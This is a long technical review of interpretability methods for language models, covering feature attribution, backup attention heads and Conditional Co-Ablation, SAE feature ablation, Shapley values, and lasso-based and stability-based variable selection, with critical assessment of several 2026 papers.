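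They therefore ran interventions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using tasks such as naming a country's language or completing a sum. They took the log-probability of the right answer as the output. Their main set of features came from disentangled feature importance, a score designed to account for dependence between features. For a fixed steering step, the median attribution was only 2.8–4.6% of the probe weight. Both *s* and *c* were typically about half the size of the probe weight or larger, so correlated activations were a major source of error but not the only one. The *c* term includes anything that varies with the feature, even at other tokens, and not just near-copies.

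For features with large probe weights, the weights were about 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering step, while attribution matched the effect almost exactly. That match is nearly guaranteed, because attribution is based on the gradient, which is by definition the response to a very small change. Ablating single features was a harder test, and there attribution predicted the right direction of change in 91–97% of cases with a non-zero effect, compared with 17–35% for probes.

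The probes did worse than chance mainly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Each probe used only the activation at the prompt's final token, so it predicted no change from ablating a feature that was inactive there, even if the feature mattered at an earlier token. Averaging the probe's input over all positions nearly eliminated these zero predictions. Even then, the probe and attribution disagreed on the direction of change for 16–54% of features, depending on the model and the kind of average.

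The choice of score also affected which features a researcher would pick. Across 28 combinations of model and task, attribution ranked the feature with the strongest steering response first in all 28 cases for a small step, and in 16 for a step as large as the feature's maximum activation. Ranking by the size of the probe weight put that feature first in two cases for the small step and one for the larger step, while random choice would do so in 3.3 cases on average. At five times the maximum activation, attribution succeeded in five cases, because the model's response was no longer close to linear. Researchers who intend to steer strongly therefore need to test features at that strength.

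Adding up the attributions for single features can also mispredict the effect of ablating them together. Guo and colleagues ablated ten features that attribution had selected on the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is". The individual predictions summed to a rise of 0.32 in the standardised log-probability of "Italian", but it fell by 0.07. They ablated only one of the ten features on its own, and its effect was close to the prediction.

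### Selectivity and causal effect

Another common way to choose features is by *selectivity*, or how much more strongly a feature fires on one concept than on others. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) compared selectivity with causal effect in GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task described earlier. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on 2,000 such prompts and took the ten features that best distinguished cases where a name was the right answer from cases where the same name was wrong. A feature's selectivity ratio was its average activation when the name was right divided by its average when the name was wrong. Its causal effect was how much ablating it reduced the model's preference for the right name.

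The correlation between selectivity and causal effect was −0.56. The feature for "Sid" had a selectivity ratio of 321.5 and an effect of 0.34, while the feature for "Jane" had a ratio of 18.8 and an effect of 1.16. Munigety concludes that ranking features by selectivity may systematically promote the wrong ones.

Ten features are too few to establish the direction of the relationship, since a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.88 to +0.10. The correlation also depends heavily on two extreme features, "Sid" and "Eve", and weakens to −0.24 without them. Munigety states that the three most selective features had the three smallest effects, but in the paper's own table "Dan", the least selective feature, had a smaller effect than "Adam", the third most selective.

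The measurements are unstable. Munigety first reports an effect of 0.34 for "Sid", then 0.85 in a later experiment on ordinary prompts, a difference of more than half the range of effects among the ten features. The selectivity ratio also changes greatly when the activation in its denominator is small. A feature that averages 40 in one case and 0.125 in the other has a ratio of 320, while one that averages 40 and 4 has a ratio of 10, although the gaps between their activations are nearly the same.

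Another result in the paper shows more directly that firing is a poor guide to causal effect. Munigety reworded the prompts, for example replacing "gave" with "it was John who handed". All ten features still fired strongly on their names, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and for the "Sid" feature it fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

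## Backup components and joint ablation

In the capped-sum model, ablating one candidate changed nothing because the other was already active. Language models also contain backup components, which contribute little until another component is ablated and then replace much of its effect. Researchers call this *self-repair*. It makes both components hard to detect with single ablations, because the backup compensates when the main component is ablated and contributes little when the model is intact.

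### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented backups are *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for indirect object identification, the name-completion task described earlier. Three "name-mover" heads in GPT-2 small attend to the name that should come next and copy it to the output. When the researchers knocked out these heads, eight others took over, which they called backup name-movers. In the same year, Thomas McGrath and colleagues named the general pattern the "Hydra effect", after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

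In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much these backups conceal. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a *logit*, which it converts into a probability. In the intact model, the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by 2.57. The table shows how far this margin falls after each ablation.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single-head effects | Joint effect |
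|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone worsens performance by about 0.3, but removing both worsens it by more than four times as much. For random sets of heads of the same size, the effects of removal were roughly additive.

The eight documented backups supplied slightly less than half of the compensation when the name-movers were ablated. Gong and colleagues measured how much each group of heads writes directly towards the right name. Ablating the name-movers removed a contribution of 2.52. The backups' contribution then rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39. Some of the rest of the compensation may come from heads that normally push against the right name and push less hard once the name-movers are gone.

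### Conditional Co-Ablation

Conditional Co-Ablation (CoAx) searches for backups by removing the main circuit first. The researcher supplies a *primary set*, the components already believed to drive the behaviour, and then takes five steps:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record its logits.
2. Ablate each remaining candidate on its own and record how far the logits move.
3. Ablate the whole primary set together and record the new logits.
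4. Keep the primary set ablated, ablate each candidate in turn, and record how far the logits move from their values in step 3.
5. Rank the candidates by how much their effect grew between steps 2 and 4, and add the highest-ranked ones to the circuit.

For a candidate *u* and a primary set *S*, the score is

score(*u*) = *E*(*u*, with *S* removed) − *E*(*u*, with *S* present)

*E* measures the size of the change in logits as the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. Suppose there are two possible next words, each with probability 0.5, and ablating *u* lowers only one word's logit, by 0.2 in the intact model and by 1 after *S* is removed. The variances are 0.01 and 0.25, so the score is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. A component whose ablation has an equally large effect in both conditions scores zero, even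 if that effect is large.

Gong and colleagues prove that scores computed for each component separately in the intact model can miss a backup entirely. Let *q* be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the output be *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*, where *b* is the backup's activation. When *q* is 1, ablating the backup has no effect and its gradient is zero, as with a component that the model ignores. When *q* is 0, the output equals *b*. If *b* is also restricted to 0 and 1, this formula gives the same outputs as the capped-sum model.

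In the main test, the three name-movers formed the primary set, and CoAx used 96 prompts to rank the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Ranking method | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
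| Best gradient method | Intact | 0.665 |
| Correlation with the name-movers' activity | Intact | 0.93 |
| Single ablation | Name-movers ablated | 0.758 |
| Best gradient method | Difference between the two states | 0.938 |
| CoAx | Difference between the two states | 0.941 |
| CoAx with a ratio instead of a difference | Ratio between the two states | 0.984 |

The gradient method did almost as well as CoAx once it used the same comparison between states, so the comparison matters more than the choice of score. Simple correlation also came close, without any ablation. The backups vary in strength with the name-movers from prompt to prompt, so a search for correlated components in this circuit would have found the redundant ones.

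A high AUC still leaves many false positives when only 8 of 141 heads are backups. CoAx's top eight contained four of the backups, and its top 20 contained six. The labels also favour CoAx somewhat, because Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the backups by knocking out the name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set of five heads, using only attention patterns and direct contributions in the intact model. CoAx scored 0.983 on this set and single ablation scored 0.444, so the labelling does not explain the result.

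CoAx's results depend heavily on the choice of primary set. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in output. Ablating these trios instead of the name-movers gave an average AUC of only 0.40. Adding four unrelated heads to the correct set lowered the AUC to 0.74, though a single name-mover was enough to reach 0.94. CoAx cannot choose the primary set itself, so a researcher who starts from the wrong circuit will probably get the wrong backups.

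### Do the selected heads carry the repair?

Gong and colleagues tested whether the heads selected by CoAx were compensating for the ablated name-movers. They ablated the name-movers while holding CoAx's top eight heads at their intact outputs, so that those heads could not respond to the ablation. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the documented backups and an average of 0.27 when they held eight random heads. Holding the eight heads most correlated with the name-movers lowered it by 1.97, though only three of those heads were documented backups.

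Step 5 of the method adds the selected heads to the circuit. If the circuit is complete, it should respond to losing the name-movers as the full model does, even with every head outside the circuit ablated. Without backups, the circuit's response differed from the full model's by 0.47. Adding CoAx's eight heads reduced this error to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave an error of 0.50. Adding the top eight heads ranked only by their effect after the name-movers were ablated reduced the error further, to 0.18, but only one of those heads was a documented backup. A small error is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right components.

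Gong and colleagues also report that ablating the name-movers with CoAx's eight heads closely matches ablating them with the documented backups. The output probabilities matched fairly well, but the margins differed by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads. The intact margin is only 2.57.

The tests on other models are less direct because none of those models has documented labels for backup heads. Gong and colleagues tested eight models from Pythia and five other developers' families, ranging from 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on a task in which a random sequence of tokens repeats. The primary set was the four strongest *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In all eight models, ablating ten more heads chosen by CoAx did more damage than ablating ten random ones. But any important head can score well on this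 test, including those that mattered from the start, and an existing gradient method did slightly better on average. In a separate test on GPT-2 small, CoAx scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head contributed.

### Recovery after ablating an SAE feature

SAE features can also look dispensable because other features supply the same information. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested this with features that respond mainly to one word and its close variants, so it was clear which output token to check. In eight combinations of model and SAE, they ablated one feature at a time by subtracting its decoder direction multiplied by its activation. Across the seven combinations with near-complete layer coverage, these ablations lowered the word's logit significantly more than control ablations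 in 178 of 208 layers.

Their measure of redundancy, *recovery*, uses the "logit lens", which converts the activations at an intermediate layer directly into a ranking of next tokens. A feature counts as recovered if, after the ablation, its word's average rank at that same layer is at most twice what it was before, so a word that ranked 40th can fall to 80th. A floor of 5 also lets a word at the top slip a few places.

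The table shows recovery and two other measures. A layer has downstream effects if ablating its features significantly changes the logit-lens reading at some later layer. GemmaScope and LlamaScope are public collections of SAEs. BatchTopK SAEs apply the TopK limit across a batch of tokens instead of to each token.

| Model and SAE family | Recovery | Layers with downstream effects | Median fall in the word's final logit |
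|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 70.6% | 25 of 26 | 0.002 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 68.0% | 25 of 25 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 62.1% | 41 of 42 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 90.8% | 24 of 26 | 0.003 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 68.4% | 24 of 25 | 0.027 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 97.7% | 10 of 32 | 0.374 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 95.5% | 11 of 32 | 0.003 |

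Recovery was 26.8% for the eighth combination, a single layer of GPT-2 small. Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope features are locally redundant, meaning that other features compensate when one is removed, while GemmaScope and BatchTopK features are more often necessary.

However, recovery is weak evidence for compensation. It is measured at the layer of the ablation, before any later component can respond, so it cannot detect self-repair of the kind seen in GPT-2 small. At most, it can show that the rest of the activation already favours the word. Features unrelated to the word also pass, and random control features did so at least 99.96% of the time. A stable rank also does not mean that the effect is small. The Llama-3.1-8B features had the highest recovery but also by far the largest median effect on the final logit, although logits are not strictly comparable between models.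 Ablating several features for the same word together would be a better test, because if they are redundant, their joint effect should be much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

The reason for the difference between SAE families is also unclear. The abstract describes a comparison on the same base model, but the paper's ablations tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and GemmaScope only on Gemma models, so the difference could come from the models. When BatchTopK and GemmaScope shared a model, their features for the same words had nearly identical recovery (67.5% and 65.6%), though ablating the BatchTopK features disrupted later layers more.

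Cho and colleagues then tested the effect of the rule that decides which features stay active. Using the same model, layer and dictionary size, they compared TopK SAEs with JumpReLU SAEs, which keep every activation above a learned threshold. Ablating JumpReLU features did more damage. GemmaScope also uses JumpReLU, so this result runs against the BatchTopK result, and the activation rule alone cannot explain the pattern. Two JumpReLU SAEs with different training recipes also differed strongly. Cho and colleagues see the recipe as the remaining candidate explanation, including the scale of training, the length of the decoder directions and the conversion of LlamaScope SAEs from TopK to JumpReLU after training.

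### Joint ablation with matched controls

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated whole sets of features that may support in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They used Gemma-2-2B, three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each, and four tasks. For each task, they selected features that were active at the final token on at least 90% of prompts and across nearly all variants of the prompt. This left between 4 and 78 features.

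They then ablated each set at the final token and tested the model on prompts it normally answers correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. For comparison, they ablated 20 random sets with the same number of features and similar activation frequency and strength. Each cell gives accuracy after ablating the selected set, followed by the average for the random sets. Matryoshka SAEs train a series of nested dictionaries of increasing size.

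| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the word that followed a sequence earlier | 95.7%, 98.3% | 65.1%, 95.7% | 64.3%, 95.8% |
| Give the label assigned to certain trigger words | 76.5%, 93.4% | 18.4%, 93.6% | 19.9%, 94.7% |
| Apply a rule about invented categories | 71.3%, 94.4% | 47.1%, 95.7% | 17.9%, 92.1% |
| Translate a word | 89.9%, 98.7% | 72.9%, 98.2% | 66.0%, 97.5% |

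Ablating the selected features did more damage than ablating the controls in all 12 cases. In the label task, ablating nine TopK features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating the matched random sets reduced it to 93.6% on average.

A control set must match the selected set in size, activation frequency and activation strength. Size matters because ablating more features usually does more damage. Frequency matters because ablating an inactive feature does nothing. If an SAE has 100 active features per token, nine features drawn at random from 65,000 will include an active one on only about 1% of tokens, so almost any selected set would have a larger effect. Strength matters because ablating a more active feature causes a larger change.

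Even these controls don't account for the features' directions. Ablating nine equally strong features moves the activations three times as far as ablating one if their decoder directions are perpendicular, but almost nine times as far if they are near-copies. Ablating a set with many near-copies could therefore do more damage than ablating its controls simply because it moves the activations further. Gong and colleagues' matched trios are a stricter control in this respect, because they match the overall change in output.

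Hoang and colleagues note that their result does not show that every selected feature is necessary. One of the nine features might account for most of the fall, or several might back each other up. Comparing the joint effect with each feature's individual effect, as Gong and colleagues did for the name-movers and backups, would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Limits on testing sets of components

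Joint ablation quickly requires a lot of compute if the researcher does not know which set to test. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by fixing one primary set, so CoAx needs only 284 ablated or intact runs over the prompts. However, CoAx measures only the combined interaction between a candidate and the whole primary set, so a positive interaction with one name-mover and a negative one with another can cancel.

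Large ablations can also push activations outside the range the model normally produces. The model may then fail because its later layers receive unfamiliar inputs, even if the ablated components had no specific role in the task. In Gong and colleagues' tests, ablating the name-movers and documented backups left accuracy at 71%, while ablating the name-movers with eight heads chosen by a gradient method reduced it to 18%. The second ablation included none of the documented backups and changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much as the first. A larger drop in accuracy was therefore poor evidence that the ablated heads were backups.

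Normalisation can also make a component look like a backup that has become active, even though the component itself has not changed. Before each main component, a transformer rescales its activation vector to a roughly fixed size. Suppose two perpendicular contributions have lengths of 3 and 4, so their sum has a length of 5. Rescaling the sum to length 1 reduces the shorter contribution to 0.6. If a researcher ablates the longer contribution, the shorter one has a length of 1 after rescaling.

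Gong and colleagues tested whether rescaling created the backup signal by holding the rescaling factors at their values from the intact model. The documented backups kept 81% of their growth in effect, while the average for other heads fell from about zero to below zero, and CoAx's AUC rose to 0.983. Rescaling had therefore added noise but had not created the backup signal. Replacing ablated activations with their average instead of zero also raised the AUC, from 0.941 to 0.974. Researchers who ablate large sets of components should repeat the test with several replacement values and check the model's behaviour on unrelated text.

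### Averaging over subsets with Shapley values

A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the components can be switched on, so it takes every subset of components into account. *Neuron Shapley* (Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, 2020) applies the idea to individual neurons, and other researchers apply it to training examples.

In the capped-sum model, whichever candidate comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. This improves on single ablation, which gives both a score of zero. But both candidates also get 0.5 in the averaging model, so a researcher cannot tell from the Shapley values whether ablating one candidate alone would change the output.

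The two models differ in the *interaction* between the candidates, which is their joint ablation effect minus the sum of their single effects. It is 0 in the averaging model and 1 in the capped-sum model. A Shapley value adds an equal share of each interaction to the component's own effect, so each candidate scores 0.5 in both models (0.5 + 0 in the averaging model and 0 + 0.5 in the capped-sum model). But CoAx, with *a* as the primary set, gives *b* a score of 0 in the averaging model and 1 in the capped-sum model.

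Equal sharing also gives each candidate less credit as redundancy grows. If any one of ten candidates could produce the full output of 1 on its own, each would have a Shapley value of 0.1 and might fall below a researcher's threshold, even though removing all ten would eliminate the behaviour.

A large model has too many subsets to compute exact values in practice, so researchers estimate them from a sample. In a random order, on average about half of the other components are still off when a given one is turned on, which for GPT-2 small's attention heads means about 71 missing heads. The average therefore depends heavily on how the model behaves when much of it is missing, which is far from normal operation.

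## The lasso, the elastic net and stability selection

Ablating every plausible set of candidates takes too much compute, so a researcher may first use a regression to shorten the list. The regression predicts a behaviour score for each prompt, such as a grader's rating of how flattering the answer is, from every candidate's activation on that prompt. The candidates can also be training examples. Each row of the data is then a training run, and each column records whether the run included a given example.

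An ordinary joint probe has no unique solution when candidates outnumber prompts. With 65,000 SAE features and 500 prompts, infinitely many sets of weights can fit the scores perfectly. The *lasso*, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, deals with this by favouring solutions in which most weights are exactly zero.

### What the lasso minimises

Let *y*ᵢ be the behaviour score on prompt *i*, and *x*ᵢₖ the activation of candidate *k* on that prompt. The researcher first rescales each candidate to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and shifts the scores to have a mean of 0. The lasso then chooses the coefficients β that minimise

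(1/*n*) Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − Σₖ βₖ*x*ᵢₖ)² + λ Σₖ |βₖ|

The first term is the average squared prediction error over *n* prompts. The second is the L1 penalty familiar from SAEs, applied here to regression coefficients instead of feature activations. If the candidates are uncorrelated, the lasso moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and stops at zero. With λ = 0.4, a coefficient of 1 becomes 0.8 and a coefficient of 0.15 becomes 0. The lasso "selects" the candidates with non-zero coefficients.

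*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) points out that when candidates outnumber prompts, the lasso can select at most as many candidates as there are prompts. A lasso regression on 500 prompts can therefore select at most 500 features, even if the model uses more.

Like the probes described earlier, the lasso can't distinguish the three toy models when *a* and *b* always match. The penalty alone determines how it treats such a pair.

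### Exact copies and near-copies

Suppose *a* and *b* are identical and the best total coefficient for the pair is 0.8. Every row of the table gives the same predictions, as in a joint probe.

| Coefficients of *a* and *b* | Lasso penalty (sum of sizes) | Ridge penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 and −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.04 |

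The lasso penalty rules out coefficients with opposite signs, but every same-sign split is equally good, so which one is chosen depends on the software. With only these two candidates, a solver that starts from zero and updates one coefficient at a time gives the full 0.8 to whichever it updates first. Reordering the dataset's columns could therefore move all the credit from *a* to *b*.

The *elastic net*, which Zou and Hastie introduced, removes this arbitrariness by adding a ridge penalty, which favours the even split:

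(1/*n*) Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − Σₖ βₖ*x*ᵢₖ)² + λ₁ Σₖ |βₖ| + λ₂ Σₖ βₖ²

The λ₁ term still sets many coefficients to zero, while the λ₂ term pulls the coefficients of near-copies together. Zou and Hastie prove that if two candidates have a correlation of *r* and their coefficients have the same sign, the gap between the coefficients has an upper limit proportional to √(2(1 − *r*))/λ₂. The square root is 0.89 for a correlation of 0.6 and 0.14 for 0.99, so the limit shrinks as the candidates become more alike.

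An even split is more reproducible than an arbitrary one, but the penalty produces it, so it is not evidence that the model uses both candidates. In the single-input model, the elastic net would give *a* and *b* equal coefficients even though the model ignores *b*. As with Shapley values, each copy's share shrinks as the number of copies grows. The elastic net can also select far too many candidates. In a simulation in *Accept-Reject Lasso* (Liu and Zhang, 2025), it kept an average of 959 out of 1,000 candidates, only 300 of which had any effect.

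### A non-driver that stands in for two drivers

A researcher can spot near-copies in a table of correlations, but a candidate that is only moderately correlated with each of several drivers is easier to overlook. The lasso may select such a candidate even with unlimited data.

Suppose two independent features each raise a model's tendency to refuse, both with a true coefficient of 1. One fires on mentions of weapons and the other on requests for instructions. A third feature has no effect of its own, but it fires on dangerous how-to questions, so it has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two.

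If the lasso used only the two drivers, it would shrink each coefficient to 1 − λ/2, leaving (λ/2)(*x*₁ + *x*₂) of the score unexplained, apart from noise. The lasso adds a candidate when its covariance with the unexplained part exceeds λ/2. For the third feature, that covariance is (λ/2)(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6λ, which is over the limit for every positive λ. Reducing the penalty doesn't help, because it lowers the covariance and the limit in proportion. These are the exact solutions for unlimited data:

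| λ | Coefficient of each driver | Coefficient of the non-driver |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

For any λ between 1.4 and 2.4, the lasso selects the non-driver and neither of the real drivers, so a researcher who sets a penalty this high to get a short list would get the wrong feature.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, give the general rule, which they call the *irrepresentable condition*:

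|*C*₂₁ *C*₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1

*C*₁₁ holds the correlations among the true drivers, *C*₂₁ holds the correlations of the non-drivers with the drivers, and sign(β₁) records whether each driver raises (+1) or lowers (−1) the score. For each non-driver, we regress it on the true drivers, reverse the sign of the coefficient for every driver that lowers the score, and add up the coefficients. Each total must lie between −1 and 1. When the drivers are independent, the coefficients equal the correlations, so the total in the example is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is too large. If one driver raised refusals and the other lowered them, the total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the lasso could recover both drivers.

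Zhao and Yu prove that, for a fixed set of candidates, this condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to find the right candidates with the right signs as the amount of data grows. In their three-variable example with 1,000 samples, the coefficients were 2/3 and 2/3. When the drivers' effects were 2 and 3, the lasso selected the non-driver first and never dropped it. When the effects were −2 and 3, it selected the correct pair at a suitable penalty.

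A near-copy of a single driver only just passes the test. If its correlation with that driver is 0.99, its total is 0.99. If it also has a correlation of 0.02 with a second, independent driver whose effect has the same sign, its total is 1.01, and the lasso will select the copy however much data there is.

The condition is hard to meet when there are many candidates. Zhao and Yu generated 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of several sizes. With 8 candidates and one driver, the condition always held. With 256 candidates, it held in 19.5% of cases for 32 drivers and in none for 64. Most SAE features rarely fire together, so their correlations may be weaker than those in random matrices. But nobody can confirm that the condition holds for a particular behaviour without already knowing its drivers. A simpler guarantee requires every correlation to be below 1/(2*q* − 1) for *q* drivers,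 which is only 0.053 for ten drivers.

### Stability selection

A lasso run on one set of prompts may select candidates that a second set would not. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed repeating the selection on random parts of the data and keeping only what recurs:

1. Draw a random half of the prompts.
2. Run the lasso on that half and record which candidates it selects.
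3. Repeat many times; about 100 is usually enough.
4. Compute each candidate's *selection frequency*, the share of half-samples in which the lasso selected it.
5. Keep the candidates whose frequency reaches a threshold π, typically between 0.6 and 0.9.

In the full version, the researcher tries several values of λ and uses each candidate's highest frequency. The method comes with a limit on the expected number of false selections, *V*:

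E(*V*) ≤ *q*² / ((2π − 1)*p*)

Here *p* is the number of candidates and *q* is the average number that the lasso selects in a half-sample at any of the values of λ. With 10,000 SAE features, 50 selections per half-sample and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 2,500/(0.8 × 10,000), or about 0.3 false selections. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises the limit to 1.25. Stability selection therefore controls the expected number of false selections, whereas knockoffs, which compare each candidate with an artificial counterpart, control the expected share of selections that are false.

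The bound rests on two assumptions. The first is that the lasso does no worse than random guessing, which is usually safe to assume. The second is that the non-drivers are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probabilities of selection. Correlated features easily violate this second assumption, because a non-driver that is correlated with a driver is much more likely to be selected than one that isn't.

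In the refusal example, given enough prompts, the lasso selects the non-driver in nearly every half-sample, so the non-driver's selection frequency is close to 1 and passes any threshold. Subsampling doesn't correct this error because it only removes selections that depend on chance.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann therefore proposed a *randomised lasso*, which randomly increases each candidate's penalty on every run. Suppose each candidate's penalty independently doubles with probability one half. In the refusal example with ample data and a small λ, the non-driver now drops out whenever its own penalty doubles and at least one driver's does not, which happens in three runs out of eight. Its selection frequency falls to about 0.63, while the drivers' frequencies stay near 1, so a threshold of 0.9 would exclude it but one of 0.6 would not. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the randomised version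 can find the right candidates without the irrepresentable condition if the threshold is high enough, the drivers' effects are large enough and no small set of candidates is too close to being redundant, a requirement that exact copies violate.

Their main demonstration used the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of bacteria, with vitamin B2 production as the outcome. They shuffled all but six genes across the samples, so that only those six could carry information about the outcome. Three of the six stood out in the ordinary lasso. Ranking by selection frequency put at least four ahead of every shuffled gene, and the randomised lasso put all six ahead. However, shuffling also removed any correlation between the six real genes and the rest, which is the kind of correlation that causes the most trouble in attribution. In further tests with real predictors and simulated outcomes, the number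 of false selections stayed close to the intended limit, even though exchangeability probably did not hold.

Later work relaxed the assumptions by defining error differently. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) draws half-samples in complementary pairs, so that each prompt falls in one half or the other, and shows that the original bound then holds for any number of pairs. A related guarantee does not need exchangeability, but it limits only the number of selected candidates that have a *low selection probability*. It therefore does not count a non-driver as an error if the lasso selects it every time.

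### Splitting the vote

Subsampling also creates a problem for near-copies. Suppose five features are near-copies of one another and track the strongest driver of a behaviour. In each half-sample the lasso picks one of them, and which one it picks depends on chance variation in the data. Over 100 half-samples it might select the five features 23, 18, 21, 19 and 19 times. Their frequencies are all close to 0.2, so none reaches a threshold of 0.6, even though the lasso selected one of the five every time. A weaker driver with no near-copies could be selected in 80 half-samples and be the only feature to pass the threshold.

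In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) gave what they believe is the first proof of this effect. In their setting, the strongest driver is hidden, and the researcher observes two equally noisy copies of it along with a weaker driver. As the data grow and the copies' noise shrinks, each copy's selection frequency tends to 1/2 and the weaker driver's tends to 1. The proof covers only cases where the hidden driver is slightly stronger than the other driver. If it is much stronger, the lasso may select both copies before the weaker driver.

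Their simulation suggests that the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. They used 200 observations and 100 candidates, of which ten were imperfect copies of a hidden driver (correlation 0.9), ten had weaker effects of their own, and 80 had no effect. Any one of the copies would have been the best single predictor, yet in the example they show, stability selection chose many of the weak drivers more often than the copies. Over 1,000 simulations, stability selection on average predicted new data worse than the plain lasso at most model sizes.

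The remedy is to count votes by cluster. The researcher groups the candidates into clusters of near-copies and computes, for each cluster, the share of half-samples in which the lasso selected at least one member. The five near-copies then score 1 as a cluster instead of 0.2 each. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had mentioned this kind of count in passing. Faletto and Bien developed it into a full method and showed that the guarantee for low selection probabilities carries over to clusters, however the researcher forms them.

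Clusters need to be drawn with care, because a large one can pass the selection threshold on size alone. If the lasso selects each of 100 irrelevant features in 1% of half-samples, independently of one another, it selects at least one of them in 63% of half-samples, enough to pass a threshold of 0.6. Clusters of SAE features should reflect how strongly the features' activations are correlated on the prompts under study, because activations are the lasso's only information about the features. Features that share a decoder direction but fire on different prompts do not compete for selection.

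A high cluster frequency also doesn't show which member matters. Faletto and Bien offer three ways to combine a cluster's members into one variable: a plain average, an average weighted by selection frequency, or only the most frequently selected member. Any of these may predict well. But if one feature is selected 23 times and another 21 times, that is no reason to believe that the model uses the first and not the second, and the half-samples overlap too much for small differences to be meaningful.

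### Accept-Reject Lasso

Clustering treats correlated candidates as interchangeable, but they may not be. Liu and Zhang distinguish true redundancy, where candidates can replace one another, from false redundancy, where the correlation comes from how the data was assembled. For example, a "French" feature and a "food" feature would look nearly identical in a prompt set that mixes French recipes with English sports reports, though the two may vary independently within the recipes or within the sports reports.

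Their Accept-Reject Lasso (ARL) looks for subsets of the data in which correlated candidates come apart:

1. Run the lasso on all the data.
2. Group the candidates whose correlations exceed a threshold such as 0.8.
3. Sort the data points into subsets with similar values on the grouped candidates.
4. Run the lasso separately on each subset.
5. If it selects several members of a group together in enough subsets, add those members to the original selection.

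Truly redundant candidates remain near-copies in every subset, so the lasso should seldom select them together. Liu and Zhang prove that a suitable cutoff can separate groups of truly redundant candidates from groups of falsely redundant ones, but their proof assumes most of what it needed to show, namely that the lasso is more likely to select falsely redundant candidates together than truly redundant ones.

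They tested ARL on simulated data with 1,000 candidates and 300 drivers. Of the drivers, 100 were independent, 100 came in ten groups of near-copies, and 100 came in ten groups with false redundancy. A perfect method would select one candidate from each group of near-copies and all the other drivers, 210 in total. The table gives results for 1,000 samples at a medium noise level. Precision is the share of selections that were correct, recall is the share of the 210 targets found, and F1 combines the two. The random lasso averages coefficients over many resampled datasets.

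| Method | Candidates selected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 96 | 58% | 26% | 0.354 |
| ARL with the lasso | 227 | 48% | 52% | 0.495 |
| Elastic net | 959 | 21% | 98% | 0.353 |
| Stability selection | 66 | 44% | 14% | 0.208 |
| Random lasso | 567 | 28% | 75% | 0.408 |

Adding ARL to the lasso raised F1 by 0.06 to 0.26 across the ten simulated settings. Most of the gain came from higher recall, and precision fell in nine of the ten settings. In the two settings with more than 300 drivers, the elastic net and the random lasso each scored higher than ARL.

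The simulations also suit the method unusually well. Liu and Zhang created false redundancy by adding a shared shift to independent variables, and sorting the samples by those variables works well to undo such a shift. The figures for the adaptive lasso, a variant that penalises important candidates less, are identical for 1,000 and 2,000 samples, which looks like a copying error.

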